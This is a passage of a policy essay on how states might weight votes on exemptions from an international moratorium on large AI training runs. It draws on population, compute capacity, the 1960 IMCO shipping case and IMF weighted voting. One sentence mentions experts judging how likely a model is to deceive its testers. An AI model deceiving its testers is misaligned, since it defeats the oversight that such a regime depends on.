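Goodin and Ana Tanasoca have proposed a different rule, under which everyone gets the same total voting power and divides it among the decisions that affect them. Angell and Huseby reject it because a person's influence over one decision would depend on how many other decisions mattered to that person. An applicant for an exemption could also easily exploit the rule by filing minor requests until its opponents had spent their votes, and then filing the one it cared about.

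Another principle gives the vote to people who are subject to a law, rather than to everyone it affects. All parties to a moratorium are subject to the ban, so each would have a claim to vote on it. The claim to vote on exemptions is weaker, because an exemption frees one state from a duty and places no new duty on the others. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties even in the best version of this principle and suggest treating it as part of the affected-interests principle. A non-developer state that wants a vote on the American request would do better to argue from the risk to its people than from its duties under the treaty.

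### Tuvalu and India

The affected-interests argument doesn't lead to one vote per state, because the stakes belong to people rather than states. If everyone on Earth faces the same risk from a training run, India's people together have about 146,000 times as much at stake as Tuvalu's, yet equal votes would give the two states the same say. The 97 smallest members of the UN could also outvote all the others, though they contain fewer than one in twenty of the world's people.

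Defenders of one vote per state can reply that a state is more than a collection of individuals. Tuvaluans have their own language, laws and territory, and under population weighting nobody would ever need their vote. This is a reasonable argument for giving small peoples some protection, but statehood is an unreliable way to identify which peoples need it. Sikkim, a Himalayan kingdom that became part of India in 1975, has more than 600,000 inhabitants, about 60 times as many as Tuvalu. It would have no vote of its own on an exemption because it is no longer a sovereign state.

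Few advocates of equal votes mention that weighting by population would give India about 18% of the votes, China 17% and the United States 4%. The American government already objects to being outvoted, and its main rival would have about four times its votes. It might well prefer one vote per state, which would give it as many votes as China.

The British geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed a compromise between these rules in *The Elementary Statistics of Majority Voting* (1946). He looked at decisions in two stages, where citizens vote in their own country and the country's delegate then votes as the majority did. A citizen's influence is the chance that his or her vote settles the national result, multiplied by the delegate's power in the international body. If a country has n voters and each is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others, one vote breaks a tie with a probability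 of about:

√(2 / πn)

Under the simplifying assumption that everybody votes, the chance that one person's vote is decisive is about 1 in 125 in Tuvalu and 1 in 48,000 in India. India's population is about 146,000 times Tuvalu's, but these chances differ by a factor of only about 380, the square root of 146,000. Penrose therefore argued that a country's voting power should rise with the square root of its population. India would then have about 380 times Tuvalu's power in the international body, and a citizen of either country would have the same influence on the final decision.

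Penrose's square-root rule assumes that people vote like independent coin tosses. In practice, parties, newspapers and shared interests push people to vote the same way, so one vote in a large country is much less likely to be decisive than the rule implies. *On the Weights of Nations* (Barberà and Jackson, 2006) shows that the best weights depend on how opinions cluster inside each country, with some patterns leading to square-root weights and others to weights proportional to population. A catastrophic risk looks more like the proportional case, because everyone in a country would be hurt together, whereas Penrose's rule suits questions that divide each country internally. Both Penrose's rule and simple population weighting also assume that delegates vote as their citizens want, which is false of many governments.

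The American geographer Joseph Schwartzberg took a more political approach in *Transforming the United Nations System* (2013). He proposed to weight votes in the General Assembly by the average of three percentages:

W = (P + C + M) / 3

P is the state's share of the total population of all members, and C is its share of contributions to the UN budget. M is each state's share if all members counted equally, which is 0.52% with 193 members. The table compares the four rules, assuming all UN members join the moratorium. It uses recent population figures and the UN's scale of contributions for 2025 to 2027.

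| Rule | India | China | United States | Tuvalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per state | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Population | 18% | 17% | 4% | 0.0001% |
| Square root of population | 4.6% | 4.5% | 2.2% | 0.01% |
| Schwartzberg's formula | 6.4% | 12.6% | 8.9% | 0.17% |

Schwartzberg's formula gives every state a meaningful vote and gives the United States more than the 4% it would get by population alone. The equal-share term protects Tuvalu, whose vote is worth about one thirty-seventh of India's. But the formula has no single principle behind it. The population term fits the affected-interests argument, and the equal-share term is a concession to sovereign equality. The budget term rewards payment, which has nothing to do with exposure to a training run, and it leaves India with about half of China's votes despite having slightly more people. States could also haggle over the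 size of each term. A moratorium could replace budget contributions with compute capacity if negotiators thought it a better basis for extra votes than money.

Population isn't an exact measure of stakes either. A training run in Texas might expose Mexico to more risk than Mongolia, and a model for malaria research matters more in Nigeria than in Norway. Angell and Huseby would set new weights for each decision. In a moratorium, this would require a debate over voting weights before each decision on a training run, with the applicant taking part in both. Fixed weights by population, perhaps softened as Penrose or Schwartzberg suggested, seem to be the workable rule closest to the affected-interests principle.

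### Expert advice without extra votes

All these rules give most votes to governments that couldn't check the technical case for the American experiment. A government that doesn't understand a request may refuse a safe and useful one, or approve a dangerous one because an ally asked. Its people would then be worse off than if it had no vote. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill made a similar argument about individual voters when he proposed extra votes for the educated.

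Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject Mill's scheme. Expertise helps a person judge whether a method will achieve a goal, but it doesn't make that person understand other people's interests better or care about them more. An engineer in California may know how likely a model is to deceive its testers, but that doesn't entitle her to decide how much danger people in Lagos should accept. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would let experts influence the decision by giving reasons that persuade the voters, so experts will still have more effect on the result without having more votes.

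They allow one exception. If all voters want the same outcome and differ only in what they know, it may be right to give the better informed more votes. Part of an exemption decision fits this description, since nobody wants a model that its owners can't control. But the applicant also wants the commercial and military advantages of a stronger model, and its rivals want to deny it those advantages. The best-informed governments have the most to gain or lose from this competition, so the exception doesn't cover them.

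Under a moratorium, technical staff could estimate the chance of an accident and assess the safeguards, and member states could then vote on whether the benefits justified the remaining risk. The Director-General's safety finding in MIRI's book treaty is a rough version of this.

Separating advice from the vote works only if the voters can understand the advice. Brighouse and Fleurbaey consider an expert's influence legitimate when voters accept publicly stated reasons after thinking about them. But much of the evidence on a frontier model would be secret, because the company wants to protect its methods and because details of a dangerous ability can help people misuse it. Many of the qualified experts also work or have worked for the companies whose requests they would assess. Member states could reduce the problem by paying for a shared staff that answers only to non-developer states and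 is cleared to see the full file. Without such a staff, a poorly informed government with an equal vote may just follow the expert or ally that briefed it most recently.

### What surveys show about legitimacy

Supporters of equal votes also make the practical argument that governments won't respect the decisions of a body in which they have little say. Research on existing organisations offers only mixed support for this. *The Legitimacy of International Institutions among Rising and Established Powers* (Tallberg and Verhaegen, 2020) used interviews conducted between October 2017 and August 2019 with 722 politicians, officials, journalists, academics, business people and campaigners from Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia, South Africa and the United States. Each person rated their confidence in eight international institutions on a four-point scale from none at all to a great deal.

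If a state's voice in an institution drives that institution's legitimacy, confidence in it should be higher in countries with better formal representation. This pattern fitted well for only one of the eight institutions, the International Criminal Court. The fit was moderate for the IMF, the World Bank, the World Health Organization and the UN climate convention, and poor for the Security Council, the G20 and the World Trade Organization. Tallberg and Verhaegen then compared individuals' answers about the IMF, the climate convention and the Security Council. People who thought their own state had more influence in an institution did not have more confidence in it after controlling for other factors. The best predictor of confidence was how democratic, effective and fair they considered the institution.

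This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that elites simply reward institutions that give their own country power, but much weaker evidence that voting rules don't matter. Someone may judge an institution undemocratic or unfair because its votes are unequal, even if her own country benefits, and that judgement would appear in the study under democracy or fairness. The interviewees also weren't a random sample, and none came from China, India or a microstate.

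Stockholm University's *Can institutional reforms improve the legitimacy of international organizations* supports the same conclusion. It reports an experiment with about 5,700 people in nationally representative samples from Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Their confidence in the Security Council, the IMF and the climate convention depended on both how the organisation makes decisions and what results it achieves. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* probably describes the same experiment, since the design is the same and the result is similar, so the two count as one piece of evidence. For a moratorium, the finding suggests that fair votes would not preserve confidence in a body that allowed a dangerous training run, and that a good safety record would not fully make up for a voting rule that people thought unfair.

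Citizens may be less impartial than the elites in the interviews. *Public Opinion on Institutional Designs for the United Nations* (2022), by Farsan Ghassim, Mathias Koenig-Archibugi and Luis Cabrera, asked people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States to choose between imaginary versions of the UN that differed on nine features. It found wide support for giving more control to bodies that represent citizens directly, which is closer to counting people than to counting states. But preferences also varied with whether the respondent's own country would gain or lose influence. Indians and Americans could therefore both call for a fair voting rule on exemptions but disagree about which rule is fair.

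## Compute capacity as a basis for votes

Compute capacity is the total processing power of the AI chips attributed to a state. Weighting votes by compute capacity would give the United States about three-quarters of the total, while weighting them by population would give it about 4%. The four arguments for weighting votes by compute are that the states with the most compute would bear most of the burden of the moratorium, that they know the technology, that the agreement can't work without them, and that their compliance matters most.

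### Cost and knowledge

The argument from cost has two premises: a ban on large training runs costs a state more if it has more compute, and states should have votes in proportion to what a decision costs them. Scher and colleagues accept part of the first premise. They expect the agreement they propose to impose costs on industry and financial markets, and they expect the United States to give up its lead in AI under it.

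A country's stock of AI chips only roughly measures what it would lose under a moratorium. Scher's agreement would let data centres keep running existing models, and Epoch AI thinks that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading AI laboratories. Google and Meta also use their chips to select advertisements and other content, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, and most of that business could continue. Some countries with few AI chips would lose a lot. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips and would get fewer orders if there were fewer frontier training runs.

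The second premise is a version of the affected-interests principle, under which the danger to everyone else also matters. The owner of a polluting factory usually loses more than anyone from a limit on emissions. A government may give the owner a hearing, time to adapt or money for new equipment, but it doesn't give him three-quarters of the votes on his own permit. A larger loss is a reason for compensation of this kind. It may also be a reason to give developer states a stronger voice when members set the general limit, because that decision affects every large cluster of chips. But refusing one state an exemption doesn't harm the other developer state and may help it.

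The argument that states with more compute should get more votes because they know more about AI is weaker. Even if experts deserved extra votes, the number of chips in a state doesn't show what its officials know. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing power they use, so the company that owns a chip often isn't the one that knows how to train a frontier model on it. A country can also host many thousands of chips without ever having trained a large model. Engineers from developer states could help a technical committee question an applicant's safety case, which is a reason to consult them or give their governments a seat on the committee.

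### Participation and compliance

Scher and colleagues justify the American and Chinese vetoes mainly by the argument from participation, which is about bargaining. Of the four arguments, only this one directly supports a larger vote on exemptions, because other members may accept unequal votes in exchange for American membership.

The need to include states with large compute capacity doesn't justify votes in proportion to compute. China has about a seventh as much compute as the United States, but a moratorium would fail if either country stayed out. China would be unlikely to join a body in which its main rival had seven times its votes. The Dutch government, which can refuse export licences for ASML's chipmaking machines, may matter more to a moratorium than several governments with larger data centres. An indispensable state might demand a veto, a permanent seat or money, and negotiators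 can't tell from its chip count which of these it would accept.

The compliance argument concerns what happens after states have joined. A country with a few hundred chips would pose little danger if it ignored the ban, but the moratorium would be over if the United States did. States with many chips would also do most of the enforcement, since they would have to admit inspectors and punish companies that broke the rules, so it is reasonable to give them more say over how inspections work.

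Exemptions are different because if members refuse an American request, only the United States has to obey. A larger American vote would improve American compliance mainly by making refusals rarer, which would defeat much of the purpose of requiring permission. The compliance argument does support a guaranteed seat, so that a state with many chips can put its case and hear the reasons for a refusal.

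### Location, ownership and control

If negotiators chose compute-weighted votes, they would have to decide which country each chip counts toward. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, separate three levels: the AI compute on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. They examined nine cloud providers with about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found AI chips in 132 cloud regions, which are clusters of large connected data centres, in 33 countries. Only 24 of these countries had infrastructure for training. If votes depended on having any of these AI chips on a country's territory, roughly 160 UN members would have none, unless the treaty gave every state a minimum.

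The United States has a similar share of the world's AI compute whether it is counted by location or by owner. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and counting other American owners would raise the US share.

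The choice matters much more to countries that host foreign companies. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operate 18% of the projects, but these account for 48% of the total investment value, which the researchers use as a stand-in for compute. Among projects described as AI projects, the American share of investment value is 56%. These are first estimates. The researchers stopped collecting data in 2024 and couldn't identify an operator for 36% of the total value.

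A government can also control chips that are outside its territory and not owned by its companies. In November 2026 the United States announced new licence rules for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for buyers headquartered in the United States. According to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*, data centres in third countries will also need an American licence to supply large amounts of AI computing power to Chinese-owned firms. If licensing power counted as control, the United States could claim many of the advanced chips in those five countries on top of its own 72%.

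Richardson and colleagues warn against treating a legal claim to authority over a data centre as control of it. Several governments can claim authority over the same data centre, and which of them prevails depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and existing agreements. A treaty that weighted votes by the compute each government controls would need somebody to judge these factors for thousands of sites.

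One member could use licences to limit another's votes under the simpler measures too. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that an American rule of January 2026 could allow the sale of up to one million chips to China, with officials deciding case by case. If these were all Nvidia H200s, which match the older H100 in peak speed, they would add about 7% to the world's compute at the time. If votes were weighted by compute, American officials would therefore be deciding how many votes China could acquire.

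### A data centre in Johor

The Malaysian state of Johor has attracted data centres from American and Chinese companies. Amazon and Oracle have each invested $6 billion in Malaysia, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026). Suppose an American cloud company runs a data centre in Johor with the processing power of 100,000 H100s. Equivalent chips would cost about $3.1 billion at the price Scher and colleagues give. The company rents half its capacity to an American AI developer and half to a Chinese one.

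Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world total at just over 15 million H100-equivalents, a unit that compares different chips by peak speed. The data centre would therefore carry about 0.67% of all votes. The table shows who would get them.

| What the treaty counts | Malaysia | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the chips | 0.67% | 0 | 0 |
| Nationality of the owner | 0 | 0.67% | 0 |
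| Control through export licences | 0 | 0.67% | 0 |
| Use of the chips | 0 | 0.33% | 0.33% |

Malaysia would have 0.52% of the vote in an assembly of 193 members with equal votes. If votes were weighted by compute and compute were counted by location, Malaysia would get a larger share than that from a single foreign-owned building, even if its own researchers had never used the machines. If compute were counted by ownership, Malaysia would get nothing for a foreign-owned site that it supplies with electricity and could shut down.

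Malaysia could also dispute the American claim to control. Since July 2025 it has required its own permit for any export or transit of American-made AI chips (AFP, *Malaysia clamps down on export, transit of US-made AI chips*, 2025), so the American company couldn't legally move its chips out of Johor without Malaysian consent.

Counting compute by who uses it would track who can train models, but it is the hardest method to verify because cloud companies rarely disclose their customers. The Institute for Progress estimated in October 2026 that rented access to foreign data centres would make up about 24% of China's total compute by the end of the year, with three-quarters of that rented compute in Southeast Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. Tenants can also leave when their contracts end, so China could lose its votes from data centres in Johor,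 Malaysia, within a month, or sooner if the United States refused the licence that its new rules will require.

The arguments for weighting votes by capacity support different rows of the table. The owner loses income under a ban, so the argument from cost supports counting compute by who owns it. Expertise lies mostly with the developers who rent the machines, which supports counting it by who uses it. The argument from participation supports giving votes to whoever can cut off the supply of chips. Compliance depends on Malaysia, whose police can enter the building, and on the American company that runs it. Negotiators therefore need to decide why compute should earn votes before they can choose a measure.

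### The Court and the ships of Liberia and Panama

Shipping states had a very similar dispute in 1959, when the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization (IMCO), now the International Maritime Organization, was electing its first Maritime Safety Committee. Article 28(a) of its founding convention reserved at least eight of the fourteen seats for "the largest ship-owning nations". The rest were for other governments with an important interest in maritime safety, such as those whose citizens worked as crew, and for the world's major regions.

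Lloyd's Register, the standard list of merchant ships, ranked Liberia third among the members by registered tonnage and Panama eighth. Foreigners owned most of the two countries' ships and had registered them under a "flag of convenience", usually for lower taxes and lighter rules. Britain proposed that the Assembly vote on each country separately, in order of tonnage. Liberia lost by 14 votes to 11 and Panama by 14 to 9, and the countries ranked ninth and tenth took their places.

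The British delegate argued that ships had to genuinely belong to a country, and that neither Liberia nor Panama could contribute much to safety at sea. The American delegate replied that the two countries together had 15% of the world's active fleet and should not be excluded. The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the Assembly had formed the committee lawfully.

The judges took two readings of "ship-owning" seriously. It could refer to the tonnage on a state's register or to the tonnage its citizens owned. Norway suggested how to calculate the second:

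counted tonnage = tonnage under the state's flag − the part foreigners own + tonnage its nationals own under other flags

The International Court of Justice's *Constitution of the Maritime Safety Committee of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization* (1960) held, by nine votes to five, that registered tonnage was the measure of ship ownership and that the Assembly had broken the convention. Under the convention, at least eight committee members "shall be" the largest ship-owning nations, and the Court read those words as leaving the Assembly no discretion to reject one of them. The drafting history supported this reading. Early drafts gave the largest owners nine of twelve seats. India wanted more room for countries with other interests in safety, and the final ratio became eight of fourteen, but the largest owners had a majority in every version.

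The Court also looked at how IMCO used tonnage elsewhere. The convention had entered into force once 21 states had joined, including seven with at least a million gross tons each, and officials had taken these figures from the register without asking who owned the ships. Members' dues also depended mainly on registered tonnage, so Liberia was paying dues on a large fleet that it was told it didn't own. Earlier treaties on safety at sea had also treated a ship as belonging to the state that registered it.

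The judges also thought the nationality of shareholders would be hard to establish and measure, whereas registered tonnage was "practical, certain and capable of easy application". Even the British delegate had called the names of shareholders an unnecessarily complicated test. Finally, the Court gave a version of the compliance argument when it said that IMCO's safety recommendations would work only if the states with jurisdiction over much of the world's shipping cooperated.

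Two judges dissented. One, the Court's president Helge Klaestad, argued that Article 28(a) set two separate conditions, and that a large fleet therefore didn't prove an important interest in maritime safety. The Court's opinion was only advisory, but the Assembly accepted it in 1961 and elected a new committee. The organisation has since opened the committee to all its members.

The nearest equivalent of a flag state is the country where the chips are, because it has jurisdiction over them whoever owns them. If a moratorium gave extra votes to "the states with the most compute" without defining the term, Malaysia could cite the 1960 opinion to claim the chips in Johor. It might still lose, since the Court relied on decades of shipping treaties and there is no comparable treaty practice for AI chips. Drafters could avoid the dispute by defining the measure, but a definition based on location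 would give companies a reason to put their chips in a country whose government would vote for their exemptions.

The precedent also supports weighted votes less than it first appears to. Liberia's large fleet gave it a claim to a seat on the committee, but every member had one vote regardless of fleet size. The committee could only make recommendations, so it needed the big shipping states to cooperate. Such cooperation isn't essential in the same way when members refuse one applicant an exemption.

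### Tonnage in later treaties

Gross tonnage, a measure based on a ship's internal volume, still helps decide when shipping treaties and their amendments take effect. The 1974 convention on the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) could enter into force only after 25 states with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage had joined. Many technical amendments take effect automatically unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's tonnage, object. Flags of convenience give some very small states a large influence under this rule, as Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now register more than 40% of world tonnage and could come close to blocking an amendment by themselves.

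Making the treaty's entry into force depend on its members' share of compute would suit a moratorium better than weighting votes by compute. It would protect a state from having to stop its own companies while its rivals continued, and it wouldn't affect who later decides on exemptions. On Epoch AI's figures, the United States and a few other states could meet an 80% threshold without China. The threshold would have to be above 90% to make China's membership necessary, but then a group of smaller states with just over 10% of compute could prevent the treaty from entering into force. It would be simpler for the treaty to name the United States and China as states that must join.

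The SOLAS objection rule transfers less well to compute. The United States has more than half of all compute, whether counted by location or by ownership, so the rule would let it block amendments alone. No group of other states would have enough compute to do the same.

### Building chips to gain votes

Votes tied to compute would reward members for building up their stock of chips. A moratorium exists to prevent large training runs, and a state that wanted to break out of it would need a large stock of chips. Tonnage rules in shipping don't create a similar danger, because a state that registers more ships to gain influence poses no new threat to the others.

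A rich state could easily afford to buy votes by buying chips. An H100-equivalent costs about $31,000 and the world total is 15 million, so a country with no AI chips could buy 1% of the votes for just under $5 billion. Most buyers want chips to make money, so votes would be a minor motive for companies. They could matter more to a government deciding whether to subsidise a data centre or keep old machines running. If all members doubled their stocks, their shares of the vote would stay the same, but inspectors would have twice as many chips to monitor.

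The rule would also penalize countries for disarming. If the United States dismantled half its chips as a gesture of good faith, its share of the total would fall from 72% to 56%, while China's would rise from 10% to 16% without China adding any chips.

A frozen baseline would remove this incentive. The treaty could fix each state's share as of a date before negotiations began, so that no state could gain votes by buying chips during the talks. However, reliable figures for a past date are hard to produce, and the baseline would favour countries that had built early. India or a Gulf state would never get votes for data centres it built later. If the treaty allowed a review every five years, members would have a reason to buy chips before each one.

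### Shares that go out of date

The faster the world's stock of chips grows, the sooner a frozen baseline becomes outdated. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grew at the same rate, chips installed after signature would make up about 84% of it two years later. A moratorium would probably slow this growth by removing one of the main uses for new chips, though nobody knows by how much.

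Rapid growth doesn't change the shares if every country grows at the same pace. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China at about 11% of world compute, measured by electricity use, and projects only about 15% by 2031. Smaller holders can rise or fall much further. Britain, Germany and Japan were traditional supercomputing powers, but Pilz and colleagues found that they now play marginal roles in AI supercomputers. Weighting votes by supercomputers a decade ago would have given these countries more influence than today's count would. Recounting every year would keep the shares current but bring back the incentive to build.

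Another possible repair is to cap any one state's share, but the cap has to apply to the final share of votes. If a treaty counted only 30 of America's 72 points and all of everyone else's, the United States would still have 52% of the votes. Holding it to 30% of the final total would mean counting only 12 of its points, barely more than China's 10. China would then have 25% and everyone else 45%. Under this cap, the United States would earn no votes for new chips, but states below the cap would still gain by building. The United States would also give up most of the advantage that made compute weighting attractive to it.

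Any rule that updates the shares needs an audited chip register. Part of this work would be needed anyway, because Scher and colleagues want the coalition to locate existing chips, track new ones and keep all but the smallest clusters in monitored facilities. The audit would still have to account for smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a central estimate of 660,000, which would be roughly a third of all China's compute. Trade records are too inconsistent to establish the number. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

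ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's compute in two independent ways, from the supply of chips and from the needs of Chinese AI models. Both estimates came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but the newsletter claims only accuracy to within a factor of ten. It also notes that peak speed leaves out memory and software, which affect how useful a chip is. Auditors would have to choose a unit, and the choice could shift votes between countries whose chips have different strengths.

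If chips carried votes, states would have a reason to declare chips they might otherwise hide, which would help inspectors, but they would also have a reason to declare broken or obsolete ones. A partial remedy, based on IMCO's dues, would be to charge members for the moratorium's inspections in proportion to the compute they declared, so that a state that exaggerated its stock would get a larger bill. Rich governments might still gladly pay more to get more votes.

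## Weighted voting at the IMF, and the gap between votes and power

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that have run short of foreign currency, has tied votes to payments since it began work in the 1940s. Each of its 191 members commits a sum called a quota, and members with larger quotas have more votes. Voting weights have been slow to follow economic change, and research on the Fund shows that a member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence.

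### How a member gets its votes

An IMF member's votes have two parts:

votes = basic votes + (quota in SDR ÷ 100,000)

Every IMF member has the same number of basic votes, which together make up 5.502% of all votes, according to the IMF (2010). Quotas total about 477 billion special drawing rights (SDR), the Fund's unit of account, so each member gets roughly 1,450 basic votes. Tuvalu's quota of 2.5 million SDR adds only 25 more. The United States had 831,407 votes in April 2017, over 500 times as many as Tuvalu, according to the IMF's *Appendix IV. Executive Directors and voting power* (2017).

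The IMF's founders gave each member 250 basic votes as a concession to sovereign equality, and let the rest of its votes grow with its quota. *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund* (Leech 2002) explains that they worried votes based purely on money would make the Fund look too much like a company. The share of basic votes fell from over 14% in 1956 to 2.1% in 1999, even though many countries joined in that period and each brought another 250. A later reform fixed the share, so it no longer shrinks as quotas grow.

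A moratorium with one vote per chip would have the same problem much sooner. If basic votes started at 5.5% of the total and the world's stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, their share would fall below 1% within two years.

The Fund uses a formula to estimate what each member's quota should be:

calculated share ∝ (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

The weights come from the IMF, and each variable is the country's share of the world total. GDP is a blend of values at market exchange rates (60%) and values adjusted for local prices (40%). Openness measures payments to and from other countries, and variability measures how much a country's foreign receipts and capital flows fluctuate. The exponent of 0.95 slightly favours small economies by reducing a thousandfold gap between two countries to about 700-fold. The variability term gives some weight to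 countries that are likely to need a loan. Votes on moratorium exemptions could similarly be weighted by exposure to risk as well as compute.

The formula only guides negotiations. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) notes that actual quota shares still differ substantially from those the formula produces. Boston University (2025) judged that applying the formula looked politically unfeasible.

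### The 85% majority

Most IMF decisions, including loans to individual countries, need a simple majority of the votes. Others need 70% or 85%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*. Changes to quotas need 85%, and amending the Fund's charter needs 85% plus the agreement of three-fifths of the members.

The United States has 16.49% of the votes, according to the Congressional Research Service, so the other 190 members together have 83.51% and can't reach the 85% these decisions require. No other country can block these decisions alone. Japan had 6.16% of the votes in 2017 and China had 6.09%.

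This American veto is deliberate. The threshold was 80% until 1969, and Leech reports that members raised it to 85% so that the United States could keep its veto while paying a smaller share of the Fund's money. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) explains that the United States has since accepted a smaller voting share than its economy would justify, to make room for new members and limit what it pays, but has protected its veto.

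The economist John Maynard Keynes, who led the British side in the negotiations that created the Fund, thought the Americans were making a mistake. In 1943 he pointed out that a high threshold also lets small groups block proposals the United States wants. For example, a group of gold-producing countries could stop the United States from raising the gold value of the dollar. A high threshold for exemptions from the moratorium would likewise make American requests harder to pass, even as it let the United States block requests from other countries.

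Most members also don't cast their own votes in day-to-day business. Most of the Executive Board's 25 directors represent groups of countries, and a director has to cast the group's votes together even if its members disagree. In 1999 Italy had about 3.3% of the votes, but the Italian director cast 4.27% on behalf of a group of Mediterranean countries. If a moratorium used such a board, Tuvalu's votes might count towards an exemption that Tuvalu opposed.

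### How slowly the shares change

China's share of world GDP rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, but its share of IMF votes is only about a third of its 2024 GDP share. The Congressional Research Service finds that China has the largest gap of any member between its share of world output and its share of votes.

The last big change was a reform that the Fund's governors approved in 2010. It doubled total quotas and moved votes towards emerging economies, making China the third-largest member. The reform couldn't take effect without American consent. The US Congress took more than five years to approve it, according to Devex's *3 things to know about IMF quota reform*. It came into force in January 2016.

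The next increase is stuck at the same stage. In December 2023 governors with 92.86% of the votes approved a 50% rise in quotas, to 715.7 billion SDR, according to the IMF (2023). Every member's quota would rise in the same proportion, so the rise itself wouldn't move votes between countries. Tran writes in *Understanding the debate over IMF quota reform* that the governors left redistribution unresolved and asked for a new formula by June 2025.

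Even this increase needs written consent from members with 85% of all quotas (IMF, *16th General Review of Quotas*, 2023). The original deadline was November 2024. By late October 2025, 132 members had consented (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent Under the 16th GRQ*, 2025). In May 2026 the Fund extended the deadline again, to 15 November 2026 (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2026). In October US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his government was still working to secure congressional approval, and that any future redistribution should use a new formula (IANS, *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*).

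These delays would be far more serious in a moratorium that weighted votes by compute. In five years, the length of the 2010 reform's delay, a stock of chips growing 2.5-fold a year would grow almost a hundredfold. If changing the weights required 85% of the votes, the United States could block any revision that reduced its own share. Updating the weights automatically would avoid this veto but reward states for accumulating chips.

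### Measuring voting power

Before 1973, Luxembourg had one vote in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community. Because of the way the other countries' votes added up, that vote could never change a result. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures how often a member's vote can change the result. There are four steps:

1. Pick a member and list every possible combination of the other members voting yes.
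2. Count the combinations that would lose without this member but win with it. Each of these is a swing.
3. Count the swings of every other member in the same way.
4. Divide the first member's swings by the total for all members.

In symbols, if ηᵢ is the number of swings member i has, its index is:

βᵢ = ηᵢ / (η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ)

Suppose the United States has 75 votes on an exemption, China has 15, and all other states vote as a bloc with 10. A request needs at least 85 votes to pass. A voter has a swing when adding its votes turns a losing side into a winning one. The United States has three swings, when China, the bloc, or both support the request. China has one, when the United States votes yes and the bloc votes no, and the bloc has one, when the United States votes yes and China votes no. The United States therefore has three of the five swings, or 60% of the power. China and the bloc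 have 20% each, although China has 50% more votes than the bloc.

Dividing a member's swings by 2ⁿ⁻¹, the number of ways the other members can vote, gives the probability that its vote is decisive if each of the others votes by coin toss. Lionel Penrose, who proposed the square-root rule, devised this measure in 1946, nearly twenty years before Banzhaf's.

### Votes and power at the IMF

Leech calculated the index for all 178 IMF members in 1999. The table shows some of his results, in percent.

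| Member | Votes | Power, simple majority | Power, 85% majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.55 | 25.40 | 3.573 |
| Japan | 6.30 | 5.55 | 3.565 |
| Germany | 6.15 | 5.44 | 3.564 |
| China | 2.22 | 2.02 | 2.698 |
| India | 1.98 | 1.80 | 2.538 |

On ordinary decisions, the United States had a far larger share of the power than of the votes, while each of the other countries in the table had a slightly smaller share of the power than of the votes. When decisions required an 85% majority, the largest members had almost equal power. The index barely reflects the American veto because reaching 85% required the support of nearly every large member.

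To measure the veto, Leech used the sociologist James Coleman's distinction between the power to prevent a decision and the power to initiate one. A member's power to prevent is the share of winning combinations of votes that would fail if it changed its vote. Its power to initiate is the share of losing combinations that it could turn into winning ones. Under a simple majority rule, the United States scored 76% on both. Under an 85% majority rule, its power to prevent rose to 100%, but its power to initiate fell to about one in 80,000.

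Leech concluded that Keynes had been right. The high threshold protected the United States from unwelcome decisions but made it much harder for the country to get the decisions it wanted. He recommended that the IMF decide everything by simple majority and choose the weights so that each member's power matched its intended share. To have 17.55% of the power, the United States would have needed only 14.06% of the votes under a simple majority but almost 70% under an 85% majority.

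Critics object that the Banzhaf index ignores what members want and treats every combination of votes as equally likely. Under that assumption, a proposal would win 85% of the votes only once in 80,000 times in Leech's data, yet the 2023 quota increase passed easily. IMF members negotiate until most of them agree and rarely take a formal vote on a disputed question. Leech replies that the index is a tool for designing institutions, and that members bargain with their formal voting strength in mind. His results are therefore useful for comparing voting rules but not for predicting how often proposals will pass.

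His case against high thresholds is also weaker for exemptions. An IMF that can't agree may fail to act in a crisis, whereas deadlock over an exemption leaves the ban in force.

### Votes weighted by compute

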